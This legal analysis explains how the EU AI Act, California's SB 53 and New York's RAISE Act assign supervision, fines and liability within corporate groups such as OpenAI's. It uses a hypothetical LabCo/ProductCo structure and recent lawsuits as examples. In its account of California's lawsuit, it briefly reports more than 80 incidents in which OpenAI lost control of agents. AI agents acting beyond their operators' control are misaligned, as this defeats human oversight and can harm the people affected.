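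### Supervision in the EU

In July 2026, the EU put more of a group's AI products under the AI Office, which also supervises its models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75(1). The AI Office now has sole competence over an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking. "Undertaking" is an EU competition law term for an economic unit that may consist of several companies.

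Suppose LabCo is the EU provider of a model, and its sister company ProductCo is the provider of a chatbot built on it. The AI Office now supervises the chatbot. Under the original Article 75, a national authority would have done so, because the article covered only systems from the model's own provider. If ProductCo also uses the chatbot to screen its own job applicants in Dublin, the AI Office supervises that use too, but an unrelated bank that does the same answers to a national authority.

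There are exceptions for medical devices and other products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. But the AI Office supervises any AI system inside a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model.

The rule also covers some companies that modify models. Cursor is very probably the provider of both its Composer models and the app built on them, so the AI Office would supervise the app. A company whose fine-tuning is too small to make it a model provider would normally remain under its national authority's supervision.

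Article 75 determines who supervises an AI system, not who owes the duties for the model, so ProductCo doesn't have to publish a training summary just because the AI Office supervises its chatbot. According to recital 31 of the amendment, the Commission already had exclusive competence over the models themselves.

The change still matters to ProductCo, because the AI Office can inspect its EU premises, copy its records and fine it for breaches of the rules on AI systems. The Office must also publish its decisions in such cases and name the parties. Those decisions should show more clearly than brand names do which companies the Office holds responsible.

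### Whose turnover caps an EU fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider is a subsidiary, the maximum depends on whether "their" turnover means the subsidiary's or the group's. For example, if LabCo has €200 million in turnover and its whole group has €10 billion, the maximum is €15 million based on LabCo's turnover and €300 million based on the group's.

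| Turnover that counts | 3% of it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| LabCo's €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| The group's €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The question makes no difference for a group with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million.

EU courts have usually favored counting the whole group's turnover under other laws. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to have decisive influence over it. Unless the parent shows that the subsidiary acted independently, the two form one undertaking and the Commission can fine the parent as well. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the court used the same concept of an undertaking to calculate the maximum fine under EU data protection law.

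*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had kept customers' data for too long. Prosecutors had asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based on the whole group's turnover, but a Danish court fined the chain 100,000 kroner, based on the chain's turnover alone. The Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the group's turnover. The actual fine must still be proportionate, though a court can consider the group's economic strength when setting it.

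These cases don't settle the meaning of Article 101. The AI Act lacks the data protection regulation's recital referring to competition law's concept of an undertaking. Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers fines for AI systems, bases its percentages on the turnover of an "undertaking", but Article 101 doesn't use the word. The July 2026 amendment left Article 101 unchanged. The amendment's new phrase "providers forming part of the same undertaking" also treats a provider as one company within an undertaking, which supports counting only LabCo's turnover.

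The best argument for using the group's turnover is deterrence. If only LabCo's turnover counted, ParentCo could keep the maximum fine at €15 million by putting its lab in a subsidiary with few sales. The result would also be lopsided, since the group's turnover could count toward a fine for ProductCo's chatbot but not for the far more powerful model behind it.

The Commission may well argue for counting the whole group's turnover. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also caps fines based on the provider's turnover. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Commission was considering counting revenue from SpaceX and other Elon Musk companies when fining the social network X under that law.

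The literal reading of Article 101 seems slightly stronger, because courts are reluctant to read a penalty more broadly than its wording. But a group would be unwise to budget for only €15 million. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt procedural rules for these fines, which can cover matters like hearings and access to the file but can't raise the maximum the Act sets.

The Commission would probably have to **address the fine to LabCo**, even if the group's turnover set the maximum, because Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only providers. Competition law, by contrast, lets the Commission fine the parent directly. ParentCo could then decide whether to fund LabCo's fine or let LabCo become insolvent. It would have a strong reason to pay, because the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model, and ProductCo's European business depends on that model.

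An undertaking isn't always the same as a corporate group. When a parent doesn't own all or nearly all of a company, the Commission has to prove decisive influence, and Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI would not normally be enough to do so. The Court of Justice held in *Aristrain* (2003), a steel cartel case, that sister companies don't form one undertaking merely because they have the same shareholder. LabCo and ProductCo probably would form one, because ParentCo runs both and they work on the same product. A founder's AI lab and payments company might not if they have separate managers and no dealings with each other.

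A nonprofit parent can be part of an undertaking too. In *Cassa di Risparmio di Firenze* (2006), the Court of Justice distinguished between a foundation that only holds shares in a company and one that also takes part in managing it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and if it also helps run the company, it is probably the second kind. It would add little turnover of its own, though.

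### Small-company relief in the EU

Under the amended EU AI Act, a group usually can't get small-company relief by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The Act uses the EU's standard definitions of small companies, which count the staff and finances of related companies. A small or medium-sized enterprise must have fewer than 250 staff, and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets.

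Suppose a lab has 100 staff, and a manufacturer with 2,000 staff owns 30% of it. The manufacturer is a "partner" enterprise, so the lab adds 30% of the manufacturer's staff, or 600, and has 700 under the definition. If the manufacturer owned the whole lab, it would be a "linked" enterprise and the lab would add all 2,000. The lab generally wouldn't add the staff of a venture capital fund with a 30% stake, as long as the fund didn't control it.

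Most of this relief concerns AI systems. The European Union's amendment lets small companies use a simplified quality management system for high-risk systems, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. It also extends a lower maximum fine to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps". Their maximum for most breaches is the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is lower.

That lower maximum is in Article 99 and doesn't apply to fines on model providers under Article 101. A start-up with a general-purpose model and €10 million in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, though the Commission would still have to set a proportionate fine.

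### Penalties in California and New York

The two states' main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the New York State Senate's text, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's June 2025 bill would have allowed ten times those amounts. In both states, the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

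The parent's revenue may make a lab large, but it doesn't raise these maximums. Five violations would cost LabCo at most $5 million in California and $13 million in New York, whether its parent had $1 billion in revenue or $100 billion. Neither law specifies how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a framework missing three subjects is one violation or three.

New York's higher penalty for later violations may not apply when different subsidiaries of the same group commit them. If LabCo breaks the law in 2027 and another lab in the same group breaks it in 2028, the second lab is a different developer and could argue that this is its first violation. A group that set up a new subsidiary for each model might never face the $3 million maximum. The attorney general could answer that the labs were a "group of persons acting in concert", but only if they had worked together on the violation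 or the training.

The duties of smaller frontier developers are still enforceable. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over any "unlawful" business practice, which could include a small lab's failure to report an incident. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law gives the attorney general a similar power against repeated or persistent illegality in business.

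These general laws can also reach a parent, but usually only for its own part in the wrongdoing. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that a defendant is liable for unfair competition only if it took part in the unlawful practice and controlled it. ParentCo would therefore be at risk if it had ordered LabCo to hide an incident, but not if it had only received dividends.

### New York's ownership disclosure

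New York makes large frontier developers disclose their owners in a statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement only has to list owners of 50% or more.

The two rules overlap when a private lab has a publicly traded parent, which is common. Suppose a publicly traded company owns 80% of LabCo and a sovereign wealth fund owns 20%. LabCo is privately held, which suggests that the 5% rule applies and LabCo would have to disclose both owners. But its ultimate parent is publicly traded, which suggests that the 50% rule applies and LabCo could leave out the fund. The first reading fits the purpose of disclosure better, and a cautious developer would disclose both owners.

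The 50% rule may also leave out whoever actually controls a company. While OpenAI is private, its Foundation and Microsoft must each be listed if they own at least 5%. If OpenAI became publicly traded, a foundation with a stake of about 26% might not have to be listed, even if it could appoint and remove the whole board. That would depend on whether "beneficially own" covers the power to appoint directors, which the act doesn't specify.

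The rule for listed companies provides that "such owner shall file" the list, but the rest of the sentence is about the developer. Read literally, this might require the parent itself to file, even though the act otherwise puts its disclosure duties on the developer. The wording is probably a drafting slip, because the section requires the developer to have a statement on file, and that statement includes the owners' names.

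The public may not see the owners' names. The published list of filers leaves out developers' contact details, and the act doesn't expressly require the list to name their owners. Being named in a statement also doesn't make an owner liable. The information mainly helps the state, which will know whom to question if a developer breaks the law or runs out of money.

### The clause that SB 1047 had

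SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met. The companies had to have taken steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when they designed their corporate structure, and that structure had to have obstructed penalties, damages or court orders.

Suppose ParentCo gave LabCo just enough money for each training run and moved everything valuable to a sister company, leaving LabCo unable to pay a large judgment. If ParentCo had done this to avoid liability, a court could have made ParentCo and the sister company pay. If it had set up LabCo years earlier for ordinary tax reasons, the first condition, a purpose of avoiding liability, would probably not have been met.

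Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has such a clause. The omission probably matters little for the penalties in those laws, because a lab that can afford an $83 million training run can usually pay $1 million. The clause mattered more in SB 1047, where the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm could reach 10% of the computing cost of training, or $8.3 million for the same run, in addition to any damages. Under the current laws, the omission matters most when a disaster leads to claims for damages that a lab can't pay.

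Congress could fill the gap with a federal law. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, counted affiliates' money toward a developer's tier, as the state laws do, but that alone wouldn't make an affiliate pay.

### When courts look behind a company

Without a special clause, a state would have to rely on veil-piercing, the general doctrine that lets a court hold owners liable for a company's debts. The doctrine is an exception to limited liability, and ownership alone is never enough to justify applying it. Section 1424 of the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws, so veil-piercing remains available in New York.

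California courts can hold a company's owner liable if the two are so closely tied that they have no real separate existence and it would be unjust to treat the company as the only one responsible. Evidence can include mixed bank accounts, shared offices and staff, ignored formalities and too little capital. An appeals court held in *Sonora Diamond* (2000) that a creditor's difficulty in collecting a debt doesn't by itself satisfy the second condition. California courts can also treat sister companies as a single enterprise on similar grounds, so ProductCo isn't automatically protected from liability.

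New York's highest court held in *Morris* (1993) that piercing the corporate veil requires showing that the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the plaintiff. But New York courts generally apply the law of the state where the company was incorporated. For many AI companies that is Delaware, whose courts rarely pierce the veil.

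ParentCo would therefore be fairly safe from liability if LabCo has its own accounts and contracts and enough money for its foreseeable debts, even if ParentCo owns all of LabCo and chooses its directors. The risk would be much greater if LabCo existed only on paper, with no staff of its own and a bank account that ParentCo emptied every month.

A parent can also be liable for its own actions, without anyone having to pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable if it operates its subsidiary's factory, but not merely because it controls the subsidiary. The same distinction makes sense for AI training, so a parent whose own staff run the training may itself be a frontier developer.

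### Which companies the lawsuits name

The California Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", which are placeholders for defendants the state hasn't identified. California procedure lets the state substitute real names later. Both named defendants are in effect parents, since the Foundation controls the Group and the Group has subsidiaries of its own.

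The state doesn't appear to have brought a separate claim under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists only the two claims in the complaint's caption, unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition claim. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

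The defendants' roles are less of an obstacle when the state sues under the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53. It would have to show which company trained the model under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law lets it seek penalties from any company that took part in the conduct, along with court orders that SB 53 doesn't mention. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

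Naming two companies can also double the penalties, because the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If the court counted 80 violations, the two companies would together owe $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading message to a customer separately. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties on that basis against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiaries over their marketing of pelvic mesh.

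The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June over harms from ChatGPT, names five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman as defendants and alleges a role for each.

| Company | Role, according to Florida | Named by California |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Governs the group, sets its safety mission and publishes the policies for its models | Yes |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Builds, markets and distributes the products | Yes |
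| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops and sells ChatGPT, and manages subscriptions | No |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core intellectual property | No |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Is OpCo's direct parent | No |

These are allegations, and Florida made them partly to show that its courts have jurisdiction over each company. They also don't quite identify who trained the models, since both the Group and OpCo allegedly develop the products. But if OpCo alone trained them, it would be the frontier developer under SB 53, and California's lawsuit doesn't name it. California could probably add OpCo in place of one of the Doe defendants.

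The advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, sued Google LLC but not its parent, Alphabet, although they did sue OpenAI's parent foundation. They want court orders rather than money, so an order against the company that runs the models may be enough. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

In an earlier dispute over SB 53 itself, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

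Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission addresses its formal requests for information to the model's provider, not to the group, and the provider or its representative must answer. If the provider has no legal personality, as with some consortia, the people authorized to represent it must answer. A parent that isn't the provider doesn't have to. But if ParentCo holds the training records, LabCo will need them to reply, and LabCo can be fined for an incomplete answer even if ParentCo withholds them, provided LabCo was at least negligent.
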